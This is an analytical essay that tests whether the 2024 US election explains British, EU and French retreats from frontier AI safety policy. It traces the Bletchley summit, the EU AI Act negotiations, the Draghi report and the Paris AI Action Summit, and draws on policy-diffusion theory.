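# British, European and French retreats from frontier AI safety policy as evidence on the US election explanation

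## The US election explanation and how evidence from other countries can test it

Frontier AI policy deals with the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the severe harms they might cause, such as help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control over the models. Governments began serious work on it in 2023, a few months after the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next two years Britain, the United States and the European Union set up testing bodies, negotiated declarations and wrote rules, but then the momentum faded. The US election explanation, a common one, is that it faded because Donald Trump won the presidential election of November 2024 with the help of technology investors who opposed AI regulation, and his administration dropped the cause.

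Britain, the EU and France also moved toward competitiveness, though their voters took no part in the US election. Whether this counts against the US election explanation depends on why they moved and what they gave up. Here, a government "retreats" when it drops, delays or weakens a safety measure that it had adopted, proposed or promised. Merely talking less about safety does not count as a retreat.

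### Where governments stood in 2023 and 2024

Accounts of the retreat usually start with the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint text with the EU. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. The participants promised only to study the risks together, build risk-based policies at home and meet again in 2024. They also agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, so the declaration already contained some of the vocabulary of the later pullback.

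Around the time of the summit, Britain launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body that tests frontier models. Ministers told the UK Parliament that it was the world's first. The journalist Jakub Kraus reports in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025) that it grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of funding. The United States launched its own institute the same month. Japan, Canada and South Korea announced theirs, and in autumn 2024 the United States formed an international network that also included Australia, France and the EU. The British and American institutes tested models that companies agreed to hand over, but neither could stop a release.

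President Joe Biden had gone somewhat further by executive order on 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, and told the Commerce Department to demand reports from companies building the most powerful models. The text in the Federal Register (2023) set an interim threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report:

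- their current and planned training runs;
- who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model.

Until official guidance on testing existed, the last item had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The reporting clauses required the company to tell the government what its tests showed, but did not require it to hold the model back.

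Only the EU passed a statute. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, distinguishes two groups of systems. High-risk AI systems are those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or policing, however simple the software. General-purpose AI models with systemic risk are the most powerful models, whatever people use them for, and are the closest category in EU law to frontier AI. Postponing the rules on hiring software is therefore a retreat on AI regulation, but not necessarily on frontier AI.

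The legal form of each measure affected how quickly it could be undone. A US president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature. To change the AI Act, the European Commission has to propose an amendment, and the European Parliament and the member states have to pass it. Britain had only promised a binding frontier rule, so it had none to repeal. Even if all three governments had come under the same pressure at the same time, the American retreat would have come first and looked the most abrupt.

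### The explanation in its strongest form

The US election explanation begins with the Silicon Valley investors who came out for Trump in the summer of 2024. An article in The New York Review of Books listed more than a dozen prominent backers. The venture capitalist David Sacks held a fundraiser that brought in $12 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI companies, promised a significant contribution. Trump's choice of JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, as running mate thrilled them. Sacks went on to advise Trump on technology. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, a critic from the conservative Institute for Family Studies called Trump's main AI adviser "a representative of Big Tech."

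Americans voted on 5 November 2024. Within days, the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* (2024) forecast a turn toward countering China and away from what its author considered the Biden administration's regulatory excesses. On 20 January 2025, the day of his inauguration, Trump revoked Biden's AI order through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancels 78 orders and memoranda in a single list. The AI order appears between one on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank, and Trump gave no reason specific to AI for revoking it.

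The explanation needs a link between the US election and policy in London or Brussels, and Kraus supplies a good one, which is that much of the international work on AI safety had depended on Washington. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, said the G7's 2023 code of conduct drew heavily on promises that companies had made to the Biden White House. The Biden administration also introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI and opened talks with China on AI risk. These projects stalled or lost priority when the administration left office.

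The new administration was also hostile to other countries' rules, and Vance said so at a summit in Paris in February 2025. That month Trump signed an order on using tariffs against foreign measures that harm US companies, such as digital services taxes. US officials later lobbied against putting the AI Act into effect.

The visible signs abroad followed in roughly the order the explanation predicts. Britain renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that, Kraus found, never uses the word "safety". Kraus concludes that the change had several causes, chiefly Trump's influence. The article is therefore the clearest statement of the worldwide version of the explanation.

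Other writers make narrower claims. In an interview for Context's *How are Trump's policies affecting global AI safety laws*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who heads a research institute at Cambridge, expected the administration to favor minimal regulation at home and internationally. That forecast covers only what the US government wants. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* calls the idea that rules block progress the "headlining message" of the Trump administration. It also blames companies that in 2023 had presented themselves as firmly in favor of regulation. Supporters and critics of the new policy agree that the election changed American policy, but far fewer have argued that it changed policy in other countries.

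Kraus, too, concedes in the same article that the Trump administration "cannot singlehandedly explain" the shift. The main example is France, which joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, about a year before Trump won the election.

### Two claims under one name

People who cite the election often don't distinguish the claim that it caused the American retreat from the claim that it caused the worldwide one, though either could be true without the other.

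Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order on 20 January clearly supports the domestic claim, because it is implausible that Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president and Trump's opponent, would have cancelled the order on her first day in office. How far US policy would have drifted anyway is an open question, and some of the drift came before the vote. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the makers of the largest models to test them for safety. Venture capitalists, including Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against it (Fortune, 2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it weeks before the presidential election.

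Something similar was under way in Congress. A press report from that year, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a campaign led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. The campaigners mainly argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Key lawmakers had already toned down their warnings.

The investors did not get everything they wanted after the election either. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* traces that defeat to a split between the technology libertarians and the populists in Trump's coalition. The coalition never had a single AI policy, which is a reason for caution about any explanation that treats it as a single actor.

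Foreign cases bear directly on the worldwide claim, because if France or Britain retreated for its own reasons, the election did not cause that retreat. They are only indirect evidence on the domestic claim. If slow growth, lobbying and the race with China were enough to make a centrist French president and a Labour government in Britain retreat, it is easier to believe that the same forces would have softened a Democratic administration's policy too. But that is an inference about a presidency that never happened, and American institutions, companies and voters differ from European ones, so a French retreat in 2023 cannot show that Trump's signature made no difference in 2025.

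### Three accounts of the foreign retreats

There are three serious candidates for what moved the other governments. They can all be partly true, even of the same decision.

The shared-pressure account holds that governments retreated separately under similar pressures, including weak growth, industry lobbying and the fear of falling behind China and the United States. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness is the standard reference for these concerns. Kraus adds that AI had begun to bring in substantial revenue and prove its military value in Ukraine, so governments would seem to give up more by being cautious.

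On the US-pressure account, governments retreated because Washington threatened or rewarded them, or because they expected it to. An article in Just Security forecast that Trump might turn against European technology rules that US companies had long disliked. On this account, a government that drops a bill to avoid a quarrel with Washington has yielded to pressure, even if no American official mentioned the bill.

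Supplier dependence gives US companies leverage because governments fear that these companies will withhold models, investment or access for testing from a country that regulates them. According to Epoch AI research figures cited by Kraus, the United States holds about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else. *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025), from the think tank Chatham House, says European governments have to deal with large US companies that resist regulation while asking those same companies to invest.

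The three accounts lead to different expectations about the record.

| | Shared pressure | US pressure | Supplier dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Moves begin before November 2024, or follow domestic events such as budgets and growth figures | Moves cluster after the vote, near tariff threats and trade talks | Moves follow companies' investment decisions and model releases, under any president |
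| Stated reasons | Growth, compliance costs, catching up | Relations with Washington, or growth as a cover | Access to models, attracting investment |
| Who asked | Domestic firms, business groups, finance ministries | US officials and trade negotiators | US AI companies |
| Rules cut | Those that cost local firms most, such as the EU's high-risk rules | Those that fall mainly on US companies, including rules for the most powerful models | Binding duties on model developers, while voluntary testing survives |

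Stated reasons are the weakest of these tests. Ministers who have given way to a foreign government have a strong incentive to cite growth instead, so a speech about competitiveness is consistent with all three columns. The timing of a retreat and who asked for it are harder to disguise.

The last row is useful because foreign and local companies mostly want relief from different rules. Very few European firms train models near the frontier, but thousands use AI in hiring or credit. A retreat confined to the high-risk rules therefore suggests domestic pressure, though not conclusively, since US companies sell hiring and credit software too. A French attack on the rules for general-purpose models could also arise without American pressure, because France has its own model developer, Mistral.

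### Why an induced retreat supports the US-centered explanation

A retreat outside the United States counts against the election explanation only if it had causes independent of the US election. If a government weakened a rule because the Trump administration threatened tariffs, the election indirectly caused that retreat too, and the case extends the explanation to another country.

Supplier dependence is an intermediate case. It involves US companies but predates the election, because they already held most of the computing power and the best models under Biden. It supports the election explanation only to the extent that the vote made companies bolder or made governments less confident that Washington would restrain them. Chatham House suggests something like the first effect when it calls the companies "emboldened." Showing either effect in a particular case would require evidence that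 a company asked for more after November 2024 than before, or that a government refused before the vote and agreed afterwards.

A country's retreat supports the claim that the US election caused retreats worldwide if Washington induced it, and counts against that claim if its causes were domestic. If a government retreated because it depends on American suppliers, that mostly supports an explanation based on American market power, which would have applied whoever won the election.

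### How policies spread between countries

Political scientists have worked on this kind of problem for decades, mostly with other policies. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) asked why so many countries freed their markets and became democracies in the late twentieth century. Two popular answers were American power and globalization, so the parallel with the US election explanation is fairly close. They call it diffusion when earlier choices in other countries systematically influence a government's decision. Their null hypothesis, the default that evidence has to overturn, is that each government decided on its own. They then separate four routes by which diffusion can happen.

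**Coercion** occurs when a powerful country, or an organization it influences, changes the incentives a weaker country faces. Its hard form uses threats and conditional loans. In softer forms, a dominant country sets a standard that others can hardly avoid or shapes how everyone discusses the issue. To establish coercion, a researcher has to identify who applied it, show that they wanted the policy, and explain how they exerted influence. The most dependent countries should also be the most likely to comply. The US-pressure account is a coercion explanation. Simmons and colleagues allow that private actors can coerce too, so this explanation can also cover dependence on private suppliers.

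**Competition** may lead governments to keep strict rules only as long as their rivals do. Once one government loosens its rules, the others fear losing investment and follow, even if nobody threatens them. Duane Swank's article, one of those Simmons and colleagues introduce, finds that other rich countries adopted similar taxes after the US corporate tax reform of 1986, and that those whose economies most resembled the American one followed most closely. Swank attributes this to competition for investment and finds no sign of coercion. If AI policy worked the same way, Britain should have followed the United States faster than France or Germany did.

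**Learning** means that a government changes its beliefs after seeing how a policy worked elsewhere. To test for it, we can check whether the policy succeeded elsewhere before the government adopted it. Learning is a poor explanation for the retreats of early 2025, because the repeal of Biden's order was only weeks old and had no results to learn from.

**Imitation**, which Simmons and colleagues call emulation, occurs when governments adopt what respected peers or experts treat as normal, without good evidence that it works. It can overlap with learning. Chang Kil Lee and David Strang, in the same collection, found that countries acted on evidence that cutting public employment helped growth and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped. Something like this may explain part of the change of tone in AI policy, where summit statements and institute names shifted within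 a few months of each other.

Competition between countries makes it harder to tell whether the US election caused a retreat. Suppose Trump's repeal made Britain fear that AI companies would prefer Texas, and Britain dropped a bill in response. British ministers would cite growth, domestic firms would have asked for the change, and no American would have threatened anything. The retreat would look like a response to shared pressure, yet the election would have been a cause, because without it the United States might not have diverged from other countries. Competition could also link two retreats that both look home-grown, for example if Britain loosened its rules because France had.

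Similar policies do not prove any of this. Gilardi (2012), in *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence*, notes that policies can also converge because governments face similar problems, or because many of them are exposed to the same powerful country or organization. Telling these apart usually means reconstructing who spoke to whom and in what order. Starke (2013), in *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion*, gives the example of Kurt Weyland's research on pension privatization in Latin America. Weyland found that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which many people assumed had imposed privatization, in most cases "only supported it once it was already under way". Several governments had taken the idea from Chile, in Bolivia's case after an official met the architect of the Chilean reform at a conference. The US government could likewise be loudly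 supporting a change in European AI policy that others began. Starke also warns that policymakers often hide outside influence, so a lack of direct evidence is only weak evidence that there was no such influence.

### Counting linked cases

In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs in some 350 societies and drew general conclusions from the pattern. Francis Galton objected that many of these societies might have taken their customs from a common source. If so, Tylor had far fewer independent observations than societies, and in the extreme case, as Gilardi puts it, "just one." This objection, known as Galton's problem, applies to almost any argument that a cause must be general because the same thing happened in several countries.

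A small calculation shows how much is at stake. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study. Say that a retreat with no visible American involvement has a probability of 0.6 if the shared-pressure account is right, and 0.2 if the election was what mattered. One such retreat favors shared pressure by 0.6 to 0.2, or 3 to 1. Three independent retreats multiply:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, against 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

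If the three retreats were independent and each favours one explanation by 3 to 1, together they favour it by 27 to 1. If all three had a single cause, such as one lobbying campaign or one government's decision that the other two copied, they count as one event and the ratio is still 3 to 1. If two share a cause and the third is independent, the ratio is 9 to 1.

Whether the retreats are independent or linked can determine which explanation is more likely. A reader who starts out thinking the election explanation four times as likely as shared pressure would be about 87 percent confident in shared pressure after three independent retreats. If the three retreats were linked, the same reader would be only about 43 percent confident in shared pressure and would still lean toward the election explanation.

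British, French and EU decisions are not fully independent. France is an EU member and votes on EU law. The same large companies lobby in all three capitals, and ministers meet at the same summits. Two decisions that the European Commission made in pursuit of one competitiveness agenda are closer to one observation than to two. Counting every case as independent would exaggerate the evidence for shared pressure, perhaps badly.

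The same discount applies to evidence for the election explanation. Kraus's evidence for a worldwide shift includes the G7 statement, the Paris summit, the Munich Security Conference and a NATO plan for adopting new technology faster. The United States and many other governments take part in all four forums, so the changes of tone there are not four independent confirmations that the election caused a worldwide shift.

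The dates of policy changes partly solve this problem. Even if European governments closely copied one another in 2023 and early 2024, they were not responding to an election that had not yet happened. Some may have started planning for a Trump victory as 2024 went on, so changes from that autumn are harder to interpret than those from 2023.

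## European moves toward competitiveness before the US vote

In the autumn of 2023, a year before Americans voted, negotiators from the European Parliament and the EU's member states were trying to finish the AI Act but still disagreed about foundation models, the large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that underlie chatbots and other products. Parliament had voted in June to put obligations on the companies that develop them. According to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, the negotiators had since agreed on a tiered approach, with the strictest controls for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest member states, then withdrew their support.

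### The November 2023 paper

On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park, France signed a declaration about catastrophic harm from the most capable models. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a "non-paper", an informal, non-binding proposal. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argues that the risks of AI come from its applications, so the law should regulate those and not the underlying technology.

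In place of statutory rules for the models, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation":

- Each developer would publish a model card, a document explaining how the model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. It could cover the number of parameters, the intended uses, studies of bias and the results of red-teaming.
- Developers would follow codes of conduct, which could borrow principles that the G7 countries had agreed in their "Hiroshima process".
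- A governance body could help write guidelines and check the model cards, and the authority would publish suspected violations.
- Nobody would face penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and did not correct the problem, the EU could create sanctions after studying the failures.

Only the model card would have been compulsory. The governments also explicitly opposed two tiers of rules, so a frontier developer would have had the same duties as a small one.

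According to Ben Buchanan, the G7 code drew heavily on promises that companies had made to the Biden White House. The three governments were therefore in effect asking the EU to move closer to American practice under a Democratic president.

Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the paper a "U-turn". It was an attempt to retreat on frontier AI in particular, since the rules for hiring or credit software were not in dispute. The ministers gave economic reasons. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology "if we want to play in the top AI league" (Reuters, quoted by DailyAI). Macron had made the same distinction a day before the paper circulated, when he warned against over-regulation (Firstpost, *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence*, 2023).

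### Mistral AI and Cédric O

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the reversal to pressure from domestic AI companies. In France that meant Mistral AI, a start-up then seven months old. Much of what is known about its lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Its account is hostile in emphasis but specific in detail. Mistral had 22 employees, yet it met the head of the European Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding. Macron also hosted representatives of Mistral and another start-up, Dust, for dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce a policy based on it the next.

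Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. That year, while still in office, O told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with different rules from the United States. In 2023 O helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would endanger the continent's competitiveness. O also held shares in Mistral that reportedly earned €23 million, and French senators complained of a conflict of interest. It is hard to tell how much O's new interests contributed to this change of mind, because ChatGPT was released between the speech and the letter, and many people with no financial stake also revised their views of AI that winter.

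Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the case on principle in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on a blog. Mensch compared a foundation model to an engine or to the programming language C. Governments ban malware written in C, but not the language itself. The comparison works well for hiring software, where the harm depends on how an employer uses it, but it is weaker for frontier models. A model may contain knowledge of how to break into a network, which a programming language does not, and a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model is poorly placed to remove that knowledge.

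In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha met with ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, the company made the same demand to regulate applications rather than models.

The heads of three American companies, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had also come to Europe to lobby on the Act. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (2024) that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it campaigned for looser rules. When the two companies announced the deal in February 2024, with a €15 million investment from Microsoft, Green members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. Microsoft stood to gain from looser rules, but so did Mistral, which hoped to build models that would compete with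 the American ones and might one day fall under the stricter tier. If Microsoft did influence the French position, it did so a year before the US election, so its influence would be evidence that American market power, rather than Trump's victory, was a cause.

### What the final Act conceded

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. Like the compromise the Commission had offered, the deal kept the tiers but weakened the duties within them. Corporate Europe Observatory complains that it dropped most of the binding obligations Parliament wanted, such as checks on fundamental rights. Developers of general-purpose models still had to supply technical documentation and summaries of their training content. Those whose models posed systemic risk also had to carry out adversarial testing, as Fortune (2023) reported. The final text exempts open models, which anyone can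 download and modify, from the testing duties unless they pose systemic risk. This exemption suited Mistral, whose strategy relied on releasing such models.

The EU AI Act treats the use of computing power above a set threshold in training as a sign of systemic risk. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory thought GPT-4 was the only model above that threshold. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, placed every available model below it in *The European Union AI Act* (2024) but expected the next generation to cross it. By either assessment, no European model had yet crossed the threshold.

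France, Germany and Italy lost on their main demand, because the law bound developers directly and kept the separate tier for the most powerful models. This first large European push against frontier rules mostly won relief for models below that tier. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable".

Macron was less satisfied. Two days after the deal, he said in Toulouse that regulating in this way was "not a good idea". Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023) quotes his warning that Europe could find itself regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent". He worried openly about competition from Britain, whose companies would not face the same restrictions, and said the EU would have to revisit the rules if it lost its leading firms because of them.

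Others in Brussels disagreed. In January 2024, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, argued that the AI Act would strengthen innovation by giving companies legal certainty (ANSA, 2024). France eventually voted for the law.

### Why France planned a summit about "action"

Macron had been more interested in AI investment than in catastrophic risk from the start. In June 2023, before Bletchley, *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023) reported that he wanted to "invest like crazy" in AI. In *Discours de Bruno Le Maire* (Le Maire, 2024), a speech for the opening of a Google AI hub in Paris in February 2024, the finance minister regretted the European habit of regulating before innovating.

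In March 2024 France's AI Commission, an expert group appointed by the government, set out a fuller program in *Our AI* (2024). Anne Bouverot, an engineer and former telecommunications executive, co-chaired it, and Mensch and O were members. The commission reported that wealth per person grew by 29 percent in the United States between 2001 and 2022 but by only 14 percent in France, and that investment in AI was 20 times larger in the United States, or three to four times larger after adjusting for the size of the two economies. It asked for €5 billion of public investment a year for five years and a €10 billion fund for companies.

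The commission discussed severe risks only briefly, dismissing "horror scenarios" and writing that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". Few people who worried about extinction thought that the systems of early 2024 would cause it, so this did not answer their concern about later ones. The commission did take cyberattacks and disinformation seriously. It also proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards, which would be an odd recommendation from a body intent on deregulation.

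The commission mainly feared that a few countries and companies would control the technology. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (July 2024), the analyst Hadrien Pouget argued that France had pushed frontier risks down its agenda partly to oppose the American and British habit of treating AI as a security matter. One rule under Biden's AI order required US cloud providers to tell the government when foreigners used their computers to train powerful models. French commissioners saw this as a way to slow foreign rivals, spy on them and entrench American dominance. So in 2024 France was resisting Washington on an issue where Washington wanted more attention to safety than France did.

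The French also worried about depending on US companies, and wanted a European industry so that they would need those companies less. The separate fear that US companies would withhold their products had some basis by the summer of 2024, when Meta and Apple had said they would hold back some AI products from the EU because of its rules. Asked about this in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), Bouverot said that the companies were only taking longer to adapt, and that a single EU law spared them from dealing with separate German, French and Spanish ones.

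By then Macron had made Bouverot his special envoy for the next summit, which France had volunteered to host in February 2025. In the same interview, on 19 July 2024, Bouverot said the event would be called an "AI Action Summit". When the interviewer asked why the name no longer included "safety", Bouverot answered that the word tends to focus attention on risks and keep people from "being on the front foot", adding "we wanted something else". France chose "action" because two summits had already produced voluntary commitments and it now wanted practical results.

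At least in public, the French made their own decision to drop "safety" from their summit's name, and they gave their reasons nearly four months before the US vote. Pouget notes that South Korea had already dropped the word from the name of its own summit in May. On the day that summit opened, Macron told technology leaders at the Élysée that AI was an "existential battle", meaning one for Europe's ability to create wealth. *Macron announces new investments in tech* (Davies, 2024) lists the five areas he wanted to focus on: talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance.

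Safety stayed on the summit program in a smaller role. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) lists the summit's five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under "trust". Working groups on these themes had met since the summer of 2024, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*. Bouverot wanted to continue the work on technical testing and check the results of existing commitments, but not seek new ones. She doubted that a discussion of frontier models would mean much to ordinary citizens.

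By the standard used here, the French planning was a change of tone, since it repealed nothing and a summit's host may choose the topics. The change was still important because these summits were the main place where companies had made safety promises to governments.

### The Draghi report

The European Commission also began turning toward competitiveness before the vote. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked Mario Draghi for a report on the subject in September 2023, according to the Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, delivered the report on 9 September 2024.

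Draghi's central claim is that Europe's economy grows too slowly because its productivity grows too slowly. The gap between EU and US output, measured at constant prices, widened from a little over 15 percent in 2002 to 30 percent in 2023. Lower productivity accounts for about 70 percent of the gap in output per person. Much of the productivity gap stems from digital technology. The Next Web's *EU must close innovation gap to overcome ‘existential challenge’, warns Draghi* (2024) quotes the judgment that Europe "largely missed out on the digital revolution led by the internet".

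Draghi feared that Europe would fall behind again in AI. According to Italy News, his report found that American developers had built 73 percent of foundation models since 2017, and that US companies received 61 percent of global funding for AI start-ups, compared with 17 percent for Chinese companies and 6 percent for EU companies. To help the EU catch up, Draghi called for an extra €750 to €800 billion of investment a year, which HSF Kramer's *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness* puts at 4 to 5 percent of the EU's GDP.

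Draghi criticized the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, most sharply. "We are killing our companies," he said of these laws in remarks reported that September (ANSA, 2024). He objected partly to the number of overlapping laws and regulators, which make it costly to operate across the EU. But he also objected to rules that try to prevent harm before it happens, and cited the AI Act's extra duties for models above the computing threshold as an example. Draghi, whom von der Leyen had asked to diagnose Europe's problems, was therefore criticizing the frontier rules themselves.

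Draghi's recommendations were milder than his rhetoric. He wanted more computing power for AI start-ups, coordinated "sandboxes" in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision, simpler and more uniform application of the GDPR, and an end to overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act. He did not ask the EU to repeal the Act. Most of the report concerns investment, energy, defense and the single market, and a government could have followed nearly all of it without changing any rule about frontier models.

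### A program on both sides of the vote

The EU turned this diagnosis into a program over the next few months, and the US election fell in the middle.

| Date | Step | Timing relative to the US vote |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Von der Leyen commissions the Draghi report | About 14 months before |
| July 2024 | Von der Leyen publishes political guidelines for a second term | Nearly four months before |
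| 9 September 2024 | Draghi delivers the report | Eight weeks before |
| 8 November 2024 | EU leaders adopt the Budapest Declaration | Three days after |
| January 2025 | The Commission presents its Competitiveness Compass | About 12 weeks after |

Von der Leyen has said Draghi's work informed the July guidelines, which came out before his report. The guidelines credited the AI Act with making AI safer and said Europe should now concentrate on leading in innovation. In the Budapest Declaration, the EU's heads of government committed to a "new European competitiveness deal" and to cutting red tape. The declaration came too soon after the US vote to be a considered response to it, and the leaders had already called for such a deal in April. The Competitiveness Compass, a plan for the European Commission's five-year term, appeared days after Trump took office, but the Commission describes it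 as building on Draghi's analysis.

These five steps belong to one program under one Commission president, so they count as roughly one observation. The French paper of 2023 and the French summit plan also overlap, since both are linked to Macron and to the commission on which Bouverot, Mensch and O all sat.

### Could governments have anticipated the result?

The election result cannot have caused decisions made before it, but the prospect of a Trump victory might have. Trump had been a candidate since November 2022. A European government that thought he was likely to win had some reason to drop rules that would provoke his administration, and to do so early enough for the decision to look independent.

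The US election is unlikely to explain the earliest moves. Trump had not won a primary when von der Leyen commissioned the Draghi report and the three governments circulated their paper. France was also in the last weeks of a negotiation whose deadline was unrelated to American politics, and several domestic companies were asking it to act.

The evidence from the summer of 2024 is less clear. When asked in the July interview what France would tell the US government, Bouverot replied that "we don't know what the result of the U.S. elections will be", then stressed that the summit was for companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. This suggests that the organizers had the election in mind, and perhaps that they wanted a format that would work with either winner. It does not suggest that they dropped "safety" from the summit's name to please either candidate. The reasons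 Bouverot gave for the name match what the French commission had written in March.

It is also not obvious that a government expecting Trump to win would weaken its rules. It could just as well have hurried to lock them in, or waited until November to see who won, which would have done it little harm. Macron was already measuring European rules against American ones while Biden was in office. In a May 2024 interview quoted by Fortune (2024), he said Europe should not apply the Basel banking rules as long as US competitors did not.

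### Did the election turn a wish into action?

A defender of the US election explanation has a good reply even after accepting all of this. On 5 November 2024 the AI Act had been in force for three months, and the 2023 paper had failed in its main aim. Macron's complaints, Draghi's warnings and France's renaming of a meeting had not led anyone to repeal or delay any part of the Act. If the serious retreats came only after Trump won, perhaps European governments had long wanted to loosen their rules and the election gave them the excuse or the confidence to do it.

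The reply is plausible, and the evidence from before the vote cannot refute it, because that evidence is mostly about what governments wanted. But the election would then explain only why the European shift went further or happened sooner, not why it began.

Even this smaller claim is hard to test by dates, because the EU had its own election. Europeans chose a new Parliament in June 2024, and von der Leyen's second Commission took office on 1 December, less than four weeks after the US vote. The outgoing Commission was unlikely to propose reopening an act it had just spent years negotiating, so the first realistic chance to amend the AI Act came in 2025, whoever won in Washington. Companies also had more reason to complain as compliance deadlines approached. European firms such as Mistral, Airbus and ASML later asked for a two-year pause, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls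 to delay EU AI Act*.

The content of the EU's cuts is therefore better evidence of the election's influence than their timing. Draghi's complaints before the vote covered both the general burden of digital law and the threshold for the most powerful models. If the Commission later cut only what he and European companies had complained about, the election adds little to the explanation. It adds much more if the Commission gave up measures that only Washington and US companies had attacked, or that the Commission itself had defended until November 2024.

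## The Paris AI summit of February 2025

On 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, France hosted the third summit in the series that had begun at Bletchley Park. France and the EU had prepared most of what they announced there before Vice President JD Vance spoke. Vance attacked European regulation, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, and European leaders promised to cut red tape. People who think the US election changed AI policy worldwide often cite the summit, where this order of events makes it look as if Europe complied with a US demand.

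### What was ready before the leaders met

The French had dropped "safety" from the summit's name by July 2024. They also planned a much bigger meeting than the British had held at Bletchley. The British had limited attendance to 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The larger meeting suited a host looking for investors but made specific agreements less likely.

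On Thursday 6 February, the French presidency announced that the United Arab Emirates would invest billions of euros in a French AI campus, AFP reported in Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025). On Sunday, Macron told the television channel France 2 that companies and funds would invest a total of €109 billion in French AI projects over the coming years. The Edge Malaysia's *France to announce €109 billion in fresh AI investments* (2025) lists €30 to €50 billion from the Emirati fund, €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield, and further investment from other North American funds.

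Macron compared this total with Stargate, the $500 billion American data-center project that Trump had announced in January. In remarks quoted by Daily Sabah, he called the French figure "exactly the equivalent for France", in "the same ratio". The two amounts are roughly similar per person, at about $1,500 in the United States and $1,650 in France.

The declaration was also nearly finished by 7 February, when officials in Brussels sent the EU's member states a text "to be adopted" in Paris. That text, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still gave the number of participating countries as "XX".

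### Monday 10 February

In a speech at the Grand Palais, Macron presented AI as a force for progress and France as a good place to build it, since its nuclear plants could supply the electricity. According to CSIS, he chose protection of intellectual property, support for creativity and protection of children to represent the European approach. He did not include fundamental rights, safety or trustworthiness, the ideas on which the European Commission had built the AI Act.

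Macron also promised to simplify rules. He said that France had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world", eWeek reported. He spoke the day before Vance's speech, continuing a complaint he had been making since 2023.

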